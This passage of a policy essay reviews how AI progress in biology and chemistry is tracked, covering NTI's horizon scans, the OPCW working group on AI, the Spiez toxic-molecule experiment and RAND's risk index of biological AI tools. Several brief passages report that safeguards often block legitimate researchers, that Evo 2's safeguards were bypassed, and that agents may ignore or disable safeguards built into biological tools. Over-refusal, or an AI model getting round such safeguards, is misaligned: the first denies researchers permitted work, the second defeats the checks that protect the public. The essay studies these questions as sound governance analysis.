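The Spring edition covers interviews and developments up to 1 April 2026 and opens by reporting "steady, incremental progress". Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April. OpenAI followed with GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Teran then added a section about these models under a heading describing them as step changes.

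They conflict less than the heading suggests. The biggest jump was in cybersecurity. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in real software, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. In biology, Teran reports meaningful gains on benchmarks. Both companies judged that their models could help people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with a new catastrophic weapon. Someone who had relied on the interviews would have been somewhat out of date about biology, the scan's main subject, and badly out of date about cybersecurity.

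One finding became outdated much faster. Some experts had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, and Teran suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were being cautious. About two weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind and a plugin that connects its coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. This ended the pause at OpenAI, though the company remained cautious and limited access to the model to approved partners.

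Unlike the rest of the edition, the added section draws largely on the companies' own announcements, benchmarks and safety documents, because the experts had given their interviews before the models came out. The edition's most important news therefore came without the expert judgement that is the main reason for the series.

Teran estimates that OpenAI was releasing a new GPT-5-family version roughly every six weeks. At that rate, about four versions appear between half-yearly editions. At least two months also passed between the Winter interviews and publication, enough time for another version. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes work on software to search for documents and filter results faster. That would help with the reading, but NTI would still have to arrange interviews and wait for the working group's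 comments. It may be better to keep the interviews for slower-moving subjects, such as laboratory automation, data and policy, and to publish a short dated note whenever a major model comes out. The April addendum was more or less the first such note.

NTI has promised to continue the series every six months. At the end of August 2026, the Spring edition was the newest on its list. A third edition does not seem to have appeared by early December, almost seven months after the May summit that Teran referred to as upcoming in the Spring edition.

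### The annual conservation scan

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, started a yearly horizon scan in 2009 because biofuels had caught his field unprepared. Governments in the United States and Europe had promoted biofuels before conservationists noticed the environmental harm. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) put the scan's annual budget at £9,000 in *Conservation issues on the horizon* and say they often spend less.

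*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2025), the seventeenth scan, used a modified Delphi process. Its 26 participants consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six as out of scope and merged duplicates, leaving 88. Each participant confidentially scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers handed out the list in three orders so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same items. They also set aside issues that more than 55% of the panel already knew about, unless someone argued for keeping them.

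Participants discussed 35 issues at a workshop in September 2025, each having already looked into four or five that they had not submitted themselves. They then scored every issue again, and the 15 with the highest median ranks made the final list. Because the ranking used medians, one participant could not move a favourite topic up the list by giving it 1,000 points. NTI's editions report no scoring of this kind, so readers depend more on how Teran weighed the interviews.

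In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) also reviewed the conservation scan's track record, tracing the 15 topics of the first scan through scientific papers and the news.

| What became of the topic after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects (including microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensing) | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Has not emerged | 3 |

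Eleven of the 15 topics, or 73%, had at least moderate effects. That is good for topics chosen because few people knew them, though it doesn't quite support Sutherland and Ockendon's remark that almost all had grown in importance. Sutherland was also assessing his own work. More importantly, the review covers only the topics that the panel picked. Researchers could fill this gap for the newer scans by following the 20 issues that reached the 2025 workshop but missed the final list. If those proved equally important, the last round of voting would have added little.

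In the 2025 paper, Sutherland and colleagues also look back at six issues from 2016. One was artificial superintelligence, which they say has developed rapidly. As evidence, they note that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process recordings and make maps. Although these tasks are useful, they don't require superintelligence. The panel had identified the right field, but its label was so broad that almost any progress would have confirmed it.

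Another issue from 2016 was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. The warning could count as a wrong forecast or as a conservation success, but the organisers accept that they can't tell whether a scan influenced what happened. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) concludes that scans should aim for preparedness rather than accuracy. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell when a scan has failed.

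Publication delays matter less here. The article came out on 2 December 2025, less than three months after the September workshop. Three months is 5% of the wait for something expected in five years, but half the wait for something expected in six months.

### The Science Breakthrough Radar

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation set up in 2019, looks much further ahead. Its Science Breakthrough Radar describes how research might develop over 5, 10 and 25 years. According to GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar*, it covers 43 subjects, which the foundation updates each year with academic researchers. The Radar also includes the views of diplomats, figures on patents, start-ups and private investment, and an analysis of public debate. In *A Letter from the Chairmen*, GESDA's leaders credit 2,500 scientists with the fifth edition, from October 2025,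 more than 100 times as many people as NTI interviewed for its first scan.

Involving so many people did not make the expectations about AI more precise. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* states that AI is unlikely to continue smoothly along its current path, that significant progress will require new approaches, and that AI will assist mathematicians. Any of these expectations would be hard to judge right or wrong on a given date. The chairmen admit that even they could not have foreseen the speed of change.

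The Radar is suited to slower decisions. GESDA set up the Open Quantum Institute with CERN, the bank UBS and more than 20 countries to steer quantum technologies before they mature. Such an institution takes years to build, and a list of what changed in the past six months would help little in planning it. An AI company deciding on safeguards for its next model has much less time and would learn more from NTI.

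### Do small panels share blind spots?

NTI chooses whom to interview, and people who work on the same subject tend to read the same papers and worry about the same things. Ursin, Taddicken and Kacprowski discuss this problem in *Anticipation through perception*, on their own German scan of AI in the life sciences, and argue that researchers' expectations follow hype, funding and what gets published. Interviewing the same experts again could make this worse, since people may defend what they said last time. After ten years of scans, Sutherland and Ockendon reported that they struggled to find participants who understood the range of new technologies.

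NTI would reply that it adds new experts each round, reads the literature and has the working group look for gaps. Teran also reports that some of the 21 experts thought genome models such as Evo were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether biology needs more data or better algorithms. These disagreements are reassuring, because a panel is unlikely to share a blind spot on a question that divides it. But Teran doesn't say how many people took each side.

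In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) secretly asked two of their 38 participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. The two devil's advocates who proposed issues supplied four of the final 20, while two ordinary participants would have supplied about one. The method brought in persuasive ideas but not many unfamiliar ones, since 68% of the panel had already heard of the devil's advocates' issues, compared with 70% for issues in general.

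Discussion seems to help as well. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, which Kemp and colleagues take as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. Part of the change may simply reflect who attended, since only 25 of the 38 participants did, and those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among the absent.

The results of that scan still support the use of invited panels fairly well. When the group met in October 2019, it listed protein design with machine learning and access to biotechnology through cloud labs among the issues most relevant within five years. Protein design has advanced about as the group expected. Cloud labs have developed more slowly, but both are now central themes of NTI's scans.

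### Can anyone score an interview?

The Winter edition predicts "significant improvements" in how agents use biological tools, but it gives no probability and no test of what counts as significant, so nobody can calculate how accurate the experts were. Editions are also difficult to compare, because Teran gives the number of experts for the Winter edition but not for the Spring one, and a change of tone could reflect a change of panel. The problem extends beyond NTI. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank their topics.

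The conservation review shows that people can score a scan afterwards even if it gave no probabilities. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar check of a long-running Delphi study in health, which found the study accurate on 14 of 18 issues. But in both cases the scorer decides after the event what counts as a success, and the superintelligence example shows how generous that judgment can be.

NTI could fix much of this by deciding in advance how to test each prediction. For example, it could ask its experts whether, by June 2027, a commercial cloud lab will have run three unrelated kinds of experiment for a week with nobody present, instead of predicting progress towards fully automated rooms. The experts could give probabilities, as forecasting panels do, and the next edition could open with the results.

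Besides predictions, the interviews produce observations about current practice that a regulator could act on. Experts told Teran that safeguards often block legitimate researchers, and that many scientists use language models more to talk through ideas than to automate research. Several also said that evaluators keep producing test results although nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable, so a worrying score doesn't lead to any particular action.

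## Science advice under the Chemical Weapons Convention

NTI publishes its scans with no guarantee that officials will read them. Scientists who follow AI for the Chemical Weapons Convention have an official route to governments, because the treaty provides for a scientific board. The board advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

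The Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias explained that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. A poison invented with AI would therefore be illegal as a weapon from the start. But inspectors work largely from states' declarations and the treaty's schedules, which list specific chemicals and chemical groups. A new molecule might not fall under either, so AI could widen the gap between what the treaty bans and what inspectors look for.

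### How advice reaches member states

The Director-General appoints the Scientific Advisory Board's 25 members for three-year terms from candidates nominated by member states. They serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024) states that they do this work outside their regular jobs. At the board's thirty-eighth session, seven outside speakers briefed the members on subjects that included persistent nerve agents, drones, machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024).

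If a subject needs more expertise than the board has, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group. It combines board members with outside specialists and has a fixed list of questions and an end date. Its advice then passes through several hands:

1. The working group sends its report to the board, which decides whether to adopt it.
2. The board passes recommendations to the Director-General.
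3. The Director-General replies in writing to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states.
4. The Council, or the yearly conference of all member states, decides on anything that the Director-General cannot do alone.

In one such reply, OPCW (2025), Arias told the Council that AI was reshaping fields such as synthetic biology and organic chemistry, and that these fields therefore needed continuous examination. States also review the whole treaty about every five years, and the board writes a longer survey of science for each review.

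This process can have lasting results. A working group on education reported in 2014, and the OPCW created a permanent advisory board on education and outreach on its recommendation. Members of that board also played a key role in developing ethical guidelines for chemists.

### The Spiez thought experiment

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came from outside the OPCW. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds a conference called Convergence every two years. Scientists and disarmament specialists meet there to look for developments that could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, to speak about how its technology could be misused.

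While preparing the talk, the company's scientists took a model they normally used to look for medicines and, as a thought experiment, used it to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the result in 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*.

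The experiment showed that people who already had such a model could redirect it with little effort, but not that anyone could make a weapon with it. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the company made none of the molecules. Some may be impossible to make, too unstable to store or much less poisonous than the model predicted. Finding out would require ingredients, equipment, practical skill and testing. An attacker would also gain little from 40,000 untested candidates, since chemical weapons that work have existed for a century. The more serious concern for the treaty is that some of the candidates might not be on any of its schedules.

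The OPCW's working group on AI later cited the study as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to search for dangerous molecules. That is plausible, but specialists ran the model using their own software. In the terms used for other AI tests, they demonstrated a capability but did not measure uplift.

The invitation worked very well as horizon scanning. It cost little and led a developer to examine its own model for a danger it had not considered before. An outside body would have needed the company's cooperation to examine the model.

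### The working group on AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, and its 2018 survey for the treaty review included a section on AI and related computing methods. It held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the Spiez paper appeared, although it did so to carry out a recommendation from 2018. In July 2024 Arias announced a working group on AI. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), the idea came from a recommendation by the board.

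The group's mandate ran throughout 2025. Arias asked it to review six areas: planning chemical synthesis, automated and remote production, data handling, predicting the properties of molecules, combining data from sensors, and simulation and training. For each area, the members had to say what had become possible, what still limited progress and which non-technical factors might speed up or delay adoption. He also asked which warning signs could reveal misuse, which AI tools were ready for the OPCW to use, and how AI might help or hinder verifying that states keep to the treaty.

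The group had 15 members from 14 member states, and only three of them sat on the board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired it. The other members included academic chemists, an Austrian army officer, a researcher from Google DeepMind and an employee of Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical synthesis. The members met in The Hague in April and September. Between those meetings, they spent three days in Shanghai at an AI centre that China runs with other emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and few other assessments of AI risk have had both American funding and a Chinese host.

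The group heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and held video calls every two weeks to keep up with new developments. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in March 2026. The group wrote parts of the report with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that people and AI together had produced better work than either could have alone. It offered no comparison to support this, so the claim is only the members' impression of their own work.

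### What the group found

Chemical weapons are difficult to produce largely because the work requires tacit skill. The group found that AI tools are taking over some of the planning and optimisation that used to depend on this skill. It was most concerned about such tools being combined with automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's machines do the experiment. The customer never buys the chemicals or equipment, so an authority that watches for suspicious purchases would have only partial information about the customer's work.

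It is hard to say how close this danger is. The group relied on a RAND study that identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations, and noted that public information on their number is limited. It also cited a review that found that the safety and security concerns about automated laboratories appear manageable if operators act early and people remain accountable. At least for now, the inflexibility that NTI's experts saw in cloud laboratories also limits what a customer could do without attracting notice.

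The group made 16 recommendations.

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI | 2 | Follow automated laboratories and build the expertise to judge them |
| Outreach | 4 | Keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning synthesis, especially those that do not check their users |
| Verification | 3 | Process states' declarations with AI, under human review |
| Staff and training | 5 | Hire data scientists and software engineers |
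| Help for member states | 2 | Pair states that have advanced AI skills with states that are starting out |

Half of these recommendations, those on verification and on staff and training, are about how the OPCW should use AI in its own work, which is understandable because it has to process large numbers of declarations, often in different languages. The group did not estimate how much AI has raised the risk of chemical weapons. Arias had asked for a review, and the group based its account of misuse largely on published studies, including the four-year-old Spiez experiment. Testers in the British government now examine the chemistry skills of current models directly.

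The group recommends that the OPCW explore using AI to look for unlisted chemicals that could become weapons, and for gaps in its controls. The results could help inspectors prepare for new threats, but they would also be valuable to an attacker. The OPCW would have to guard them closely, as it already reports blocking highly targeted cyberattacks.

The group concluded that AI changes too quickly for any single, time-limited assessment to be sufficient, and its first recommendation is to continue monitoring. It suggested periodic assessments by staff, expert meetings or new groups under the board, but did not set an interval or specify what to measure each time. In 2025 the OPCW started using an AI-supported platform that scans publications, patents and news to find equipment that inspectors might test and use. Arias did not mention using it to search for threats.

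### What states did with the report

On 10 March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the report was on the OPCW's website but still needed the board's formal adoption and then his endorsement. The next day the OPCW issued a press release calling it a "landmark report", according to the catalogue in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The summary of the group's September meeting (OPCW, 2025) gives 5–8 May 2026 as the dates of the board's next session. Sabrina Dallafior succeeded Arias in July. The OPCW does not seem to have announced either step by early December.

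States began to respond before these formalities were complete. At the March session, Germany welcomed the recommendations and said that it looked forward to concrete steps (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). It also welcomed a new post of AI advisor at the OPCW, which partly follows the group's advice on hiring. In June the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul to AI for the first time (Indian Chemical News, 2026, *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul*).

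China held a four-day course on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September. A Chinese vice-minister offered there to work with other countries on more AI "public goods" for the treaty, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Nearly 50 people from 31 countries took part, and the programme included a tabletop exercise, according to 周's *我国将打造更多禁化武履约领域人工智能公共产品* (2026). The course fits the group's recommendations on training, but it was the second of its kind and may well have taken place without them.

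At the annual conference in November, British diplomats said the OPCW must anticipate the changes AI brings rather than react to them. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, they proposed using the time before the next treaty review, in 2028, to update the OPCW's expertise and verification tools. These statements and workshops show interest, but none commits states to a particular recommendation.

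### Legal standing, speed and access

The OPCW's greatest advantage is that its advice goes to people who can act on it. Its member states must pass national laws to implement the treaty, and its inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2025. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable science advisory board in February 2024, when the IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to try out what such a board might do. The experts chose AI as the topic for this trial.

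The process is slow, however. The working group's report came twenty months after the group was announced. Over roughly the same period, the length of the software tasks that AI can finish alone, as measured by METR, rose from minutes to hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-Rosalind, which had already made NTI's Spring scan out of date, both appeared within six weeks of the OPCW's press release and before the board's May session. The group worked quickly by the standards of treaty bodies, and its advice on hiring and data will not go out of date in a few months. Its description of what AI can do will go out of date much sooner, and would be more useful as a short note that the board updated at each session.

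The members agreed their findings and recommendations by consensus. Governments would find it difficult to dismiss the conclusions as a rival's propaganda, because scientists from China, the United States and a dozen other countries all accepted them. But consensus also favours cautious wording. The group's list of recommendations set no deadlines and gave no costs, although Arias had asked for both short-term and long-term actions. States can therefore easily welcome all 16 recommendations without funding any, particularly when late contributions have forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its reserves.

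The need for consensus does not always prevent action. In February 2026 five European governments announced that a toxin had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. By November the Executive Council had unanimously backed a decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse such toxins. States probably find it easier to agree after a recent death, though the announcement may not have caused the decision. No comparable case involving AI is publicly known.

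Access to company models is probably the hardest problem. OPCW inspectors can enter a chemical plant, but they have no right to examine an AI model. The working group acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic was among the group's members or invited speakers. The group wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms. Most of those signs would appear in the companies' records, and national authorities could act on them only if the companies looked for them and reported what they found.

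The OPCW has no power to demand such reports, but its member states could require them by law from companies on their territory. The outreach the group recommends could also help. Spiez Laboratory had no power over Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, but it learned what the company's model could do by inviting the company's scientists to give a talk.

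## A risk index of AI tools for biology

The OPCW's working group recommended a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. In biology, researchers had already gone further and rated individual tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. The index sorts 57 of the most advanced tools, selected from more than 1,100 publicly available ones, by how urgently their risk of misuse should be reduced. The European study of 480 biological models instead rated their readiness for use.

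Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that safety rules written for chatbots fit AI tools for biology badly. A company that runs a chatbot can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and few companies can afford to build a leading one. Many biological tools, by contrast, need only modest computing power and open data, and their developers work in dozens of countries. Once a developer releases a tool openly, nobody can recall it.

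### From 1,131 tools to 57

The team began by defining eight categories of AI tools. Four cover the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), proteins, small molecules and genomes. Three cover the properties of pathogens, their interactions with hosts, and the immune system and vaccines. The last covers software that plans, simulates or automates experiments.

A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and targeted searches added 45, for a total of 1,131 tools from 76 countries. The team judged that 367 of them might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and narrowed these to a "minimal set" of 57 from 24 countries. Most of the 57 were released in the 18 months before the research.

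The team chose the 57 tools partly for variety, so that each category would cover a range of tasks, several types of software and different capabilities relevant to misuse. This is a sensible way to survey a field with limited staff, but a tool could miss the final set because it resembled one already in it. The 310 shortlisted tools that the team left out may therefore include some as worrying as the worst of the 57. For the same reason, percentages of the 57 describe a varied sample of advanced tools and can't be applied to the whole field.

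### How a score becomes a colour

The index gives each of the 57 tools a score that combines its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. The score places the tool in one of three bands. Red tools are a high priority for reducing risk, amber tools need a case-by-case review, and the rest need no immediate action.

An invented tool shows how such a score behaves. The scale, formula and cut-offs below are also invented and are not those of the index. Suppose a university group releases software that suggests changes to industrial enzymes so that they survive heat. Raters score it from 1 to 5 on three points. They give it 3 for misuse-relevant capability, because the method is not limited to industrial enzymes. They give it 4 for maturity, because other laboratories have confirmed the results, and 5 for availability, because anyone can download it. The composite is the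 capability score multiplied by the average of the other two:

3 × (4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 13.5, out of a possible 25.

If amber starts at 10 and red at 16, the tool is amber. The other rows of the table change one score at a time.

| Case | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Composite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13.5 | Amber |
| Release to vetted users only | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | No immediate action |
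| Open release, raters think it less capable | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | No immediate action |
| Open release, raters think it more capable | 4 | 4 | 5 | 18 | Red |

A one-point difference in the capability score is enough to move this tool up or down a band, so anyone acting on its colour would want to know how closely the raters agreed. Vetting users also moves the tool out of amber, but only if the developers do it before release, because a new access policy changes very little once thousands of people have downloaded the software.

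### Thirteen red tools

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red and 15 amber, leaving 29 that needed no immediate action. According to the index, several of the red tools enable functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so this function is dual-use.

Many of the red tools are easy to obtain. Eight of the 13 (61.5%) are fully open source, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. The report also cites a separate study of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

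People can freely download 61.5% of the tools rated red, but that doesn't show that developers who share their work build more dangerous tools. Availability is part of the score, so an open tool is more likely to be red than a restricted tool with the same abilities. A fair test would compare open and closed tools on capability alone.

A red rating has no legal effect. RAND wants developers to assess tools before building and releasing them, and funders to pay for safeguards in proportion to the risk. Zakaria also calls for urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that might enforce such measures. They reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that could apply to protein engineering, the category in which the index recommended the most immediate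 action. None creates an enforceable duty when an AI system produces a protein design. The closest rules take effect later, when someone orders synthetic DNA.

RAND Europe and NTI ran a workshop in Paris in 2025 where about 25 experts discussed this problem. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for "if-then" frameworks, in which a measurable trigger leads to a response agreed in advance. A red rating could be such a trigger. For example, a research funder could require independent testing of any tool rated red before its developers receive their next grant.

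The index rates a tool without considering who is using it, but a program that is useless to a beginner could be dangerous in a well-equipped state laboratory. In February 2026 RAND published a risk-scoring tool that takes the user into account. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how well AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, RAND's tool combines an assessment of an actor's capacity with risk factors for the biological change involved, such as an effect on how a pathogen spreads.

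### The Risk Index Observatory

The index describes the field as it was in 2025, and RAND acknowledges that existing assessments of these tools are mostly static. Its planned successor, the Risk Index Observatory, is supposed to work continuously:

1. Automated web searches find new tools soon after their release.
2. A language model specialised in the field reads the technical descriptions and does a first screening.
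3. Experts review the tools that seem to matter, looking at capability, accessibility and potential for misuse.
4. RAND publishes summaries and charts on a public website and gives trusted government users more detailed assessments.

RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and the calculator would estimate the model's risk and suggest voluntary safeguards.

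Little of this seems to be running. Zakaria presented the observatory as a plan in January 2026. RAND called it a "continuously updated" platform in an entry dated 1 June 2026 on its *terrorism risk management* page, but says on the project's own page that it "is developing" the platform and that automated searches will come "eventually". No public website appears to have opened by early December. RAND has an inventory of tools from its first round, but it will not be monitoring them until it completes a second.

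The automated steps will need checking. About one in five tools in the original index came from experts or targeted searches rather than the literature search, so software that searches only papers would probably miss a similar share. Existing databases have gaps too. Manlangit and colleagues found three versions of the protein design tool RFdiffusion in one of Epoch AI's datasets, but only the original in a more general one. ProteinMPNN, another influential tool, was missing altogether. The screening step could miss more tools, since no expert would see a tool that the language model had wrongly rejected. RAND could measure how often this happens by asking its experts to review a random sample of the rejected tools every few months.

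The calculator depends on honest answers from developers, and a careless or malicious developer has no reason to use it. It could still help a conscientious research group that has never thought about misuse. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not thought about it before its invitation from Spiez. RAND says the calculator will not work as a safety certificate, which is wise because developers might otherwise advertise a low score they had given themselves.

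### Would a public list help attackers?

A ranking of tools by their potential for misuse could save an attacker some research. The index does not name the 57 tools, and Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution. The public can learn how many tools are rated red and which category needs the most attention, but not which specific tools are red.

Withholding the names of tools gives only partial protection, because the tools are public and their developers promote them in journals. In a paper written at a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues used public data to identify 42 protein engineering models from American institutions and 11 from British ones. Still, a list of 53 models is much less useful to an attacker than a list of the few most dangerous. The team therefore published its code and policy dashboard but withheld the files that link particular tools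 to risks.

Withholding the ratings also prevents outside researchers from checking them and funders from looking up whether they are paying for a red tool. These problems are an argument for tiered publication, in which everyone sees the general findings and a smaller group sees the sensitive details. In RAND's plan, the smaller group is trusted government users. That leaves out the developers, who are usually the only people able to add safeguards to a tool, and independent scientists who might find mistakes in the ratings. RAND could privately tell the developers of each red tool about its rating and let a few outside reviewers check the scores in confidence, without publishing any names.

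Tiers also require careful checks that each file's label matches who can read it. Three of Zakaria's slides, including a harmless one with the search counts, are marked "not cleared for public release", but anyone can read them online. The label may be left over from a draft. The same mistake would be serious with a file that lists tools by name.

On balance, the objection is a good reason to withhold the tools' names from the public, but a weak reason not to make the index. The people most capable of misusing these tools can read the original papers, while most officials lack the time or training to.

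### Ratings made from descriptions

The ratings depend largely on what people have written about the tools, and developers have reasons to describe their work favourably. MULTI-evolve, the protein-improvement system in the European study, looked much less impressive after independent researchers examined its predictions. A similar doubt applies to one of the functions that put tools in the red band, because NTI reported in its Spring scan that large models trained on biological data still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations. Some of the red tools may be specialised programs that do this better, but a published description alone would not be enough to confirm that.

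Descriptions can also make a tool look safer than it is. A rater who had read only the original Evo 2 paper might have overrated the model's safeguards, which other researchers later bypassed.

Experts also disagree about whole categories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review with its own risk tiers, puts protein design in a moderate tier and treats it as a leading concern mainly when the user can also get the designs made. In the index, protein engineering was the category most in need of immediate action. Both assessments could be right, because a category with many tools can contain several red ones even if most are harmless. The review describes its tiers as an aid to coordination rather than a validated scoring system, and the index's colours should be read with the same caution.

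Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to test properly, and rough ratings are good enough for that if the tests follow. A false alarm then wastes a few weeks of some testers' time. A dangerous tool in the lowest band is a bigger problem, because nobody would plan to test it. Testing a handful of the 29 tools in that band along with the 13 red ones would give some idea of how often dangerous tools are rated too low.

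### General-purpose models and specialised work

The index covers specialised tools. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code.

The main laboratory experiment involved minibinders, small proteins designed to bind to a target. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where the minibinder should attach. The model wrote code that generated shapes. A specialised model then proposed sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas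 que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the number of successes per target ranged from 18, for a protein involved in inflammation, to one.

The original study of RFdiffusion reported success rates above 10.9%. But Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI* points out that such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. A protein can also bind to a target without changing what the target does.

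In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. For three new protein shapes, 14 of 107 designs (13.1%) bound. In a computer test of building proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria in 43.7% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The models were much weaker at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the internal model averaged 0.38, while a specialised tool averaged 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

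UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI replies that for one new structure, its model wrote two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI is not the only company with such models. In early November, a researcher at the firm Phylo found that Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised tools to remain better at most individual tasks.

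The index is therefore still useful, but its coverage is shrinking. If more protein design moves into general-purpose models, even a complete inventory of specialised tools will describe less of what people can do. Control may become easier in one respect, because a company that runs a closed model can monitor its use and block dangerous requests, which nobody can do with a program on someone's own computer. This does not apply to general-purpose models with downloadable weights.

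General-purpose models also change the risk of the specialised tools. Many of these tools are hard to use because a scientist has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, often write code and interpret the output. An AI agent can do part of this work. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the index, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to ask agents biological questions, and the agents to run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language.

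*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies two dangers of combining agents with biological tools. Agents could let less skilled people use advanced tools, and they could help experts do things that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It concludes that evaluators should test models and tools together, since each may look fairly harmless alone.

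General-purpose models can also affect the availability score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off. The model did very well at reproducing published biological AI tools. In the invented example, the enzyme software scored 9 and stayed out of amber because its developers released it only to vetted users. If a general-purpose model could rebuild the software from the published paper, raters might raise its availability score from 2 to 4. Its overall score would then rise to 12, which would make it amber even though its developers had changed nothing.

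RAND has designed the observatory mainly to find and rate new tools, but it would also have to rate old ones again whenever a much better general-purpose model came out. Testing all 57 tools with five leading models would mean 285 combinations, not counting tools used in sequence. Testing only the 13 red tools would mean 65, which a well-funded team could manage, so testers could at least use the index to decide where to begin.

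Neither RAND nor the companies can do this well alone. The Forum says that AI developers are not in a position to monitor the whole range of biological tools, but can watch how their own agents use them. RAND is better placed to survey the tools than to watch the agents. It could share its list of red tools with the companies in confidence, and the companies could report how well their agents run those tools.

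## Government testing of AI models' scientific skills in the United Kingdom

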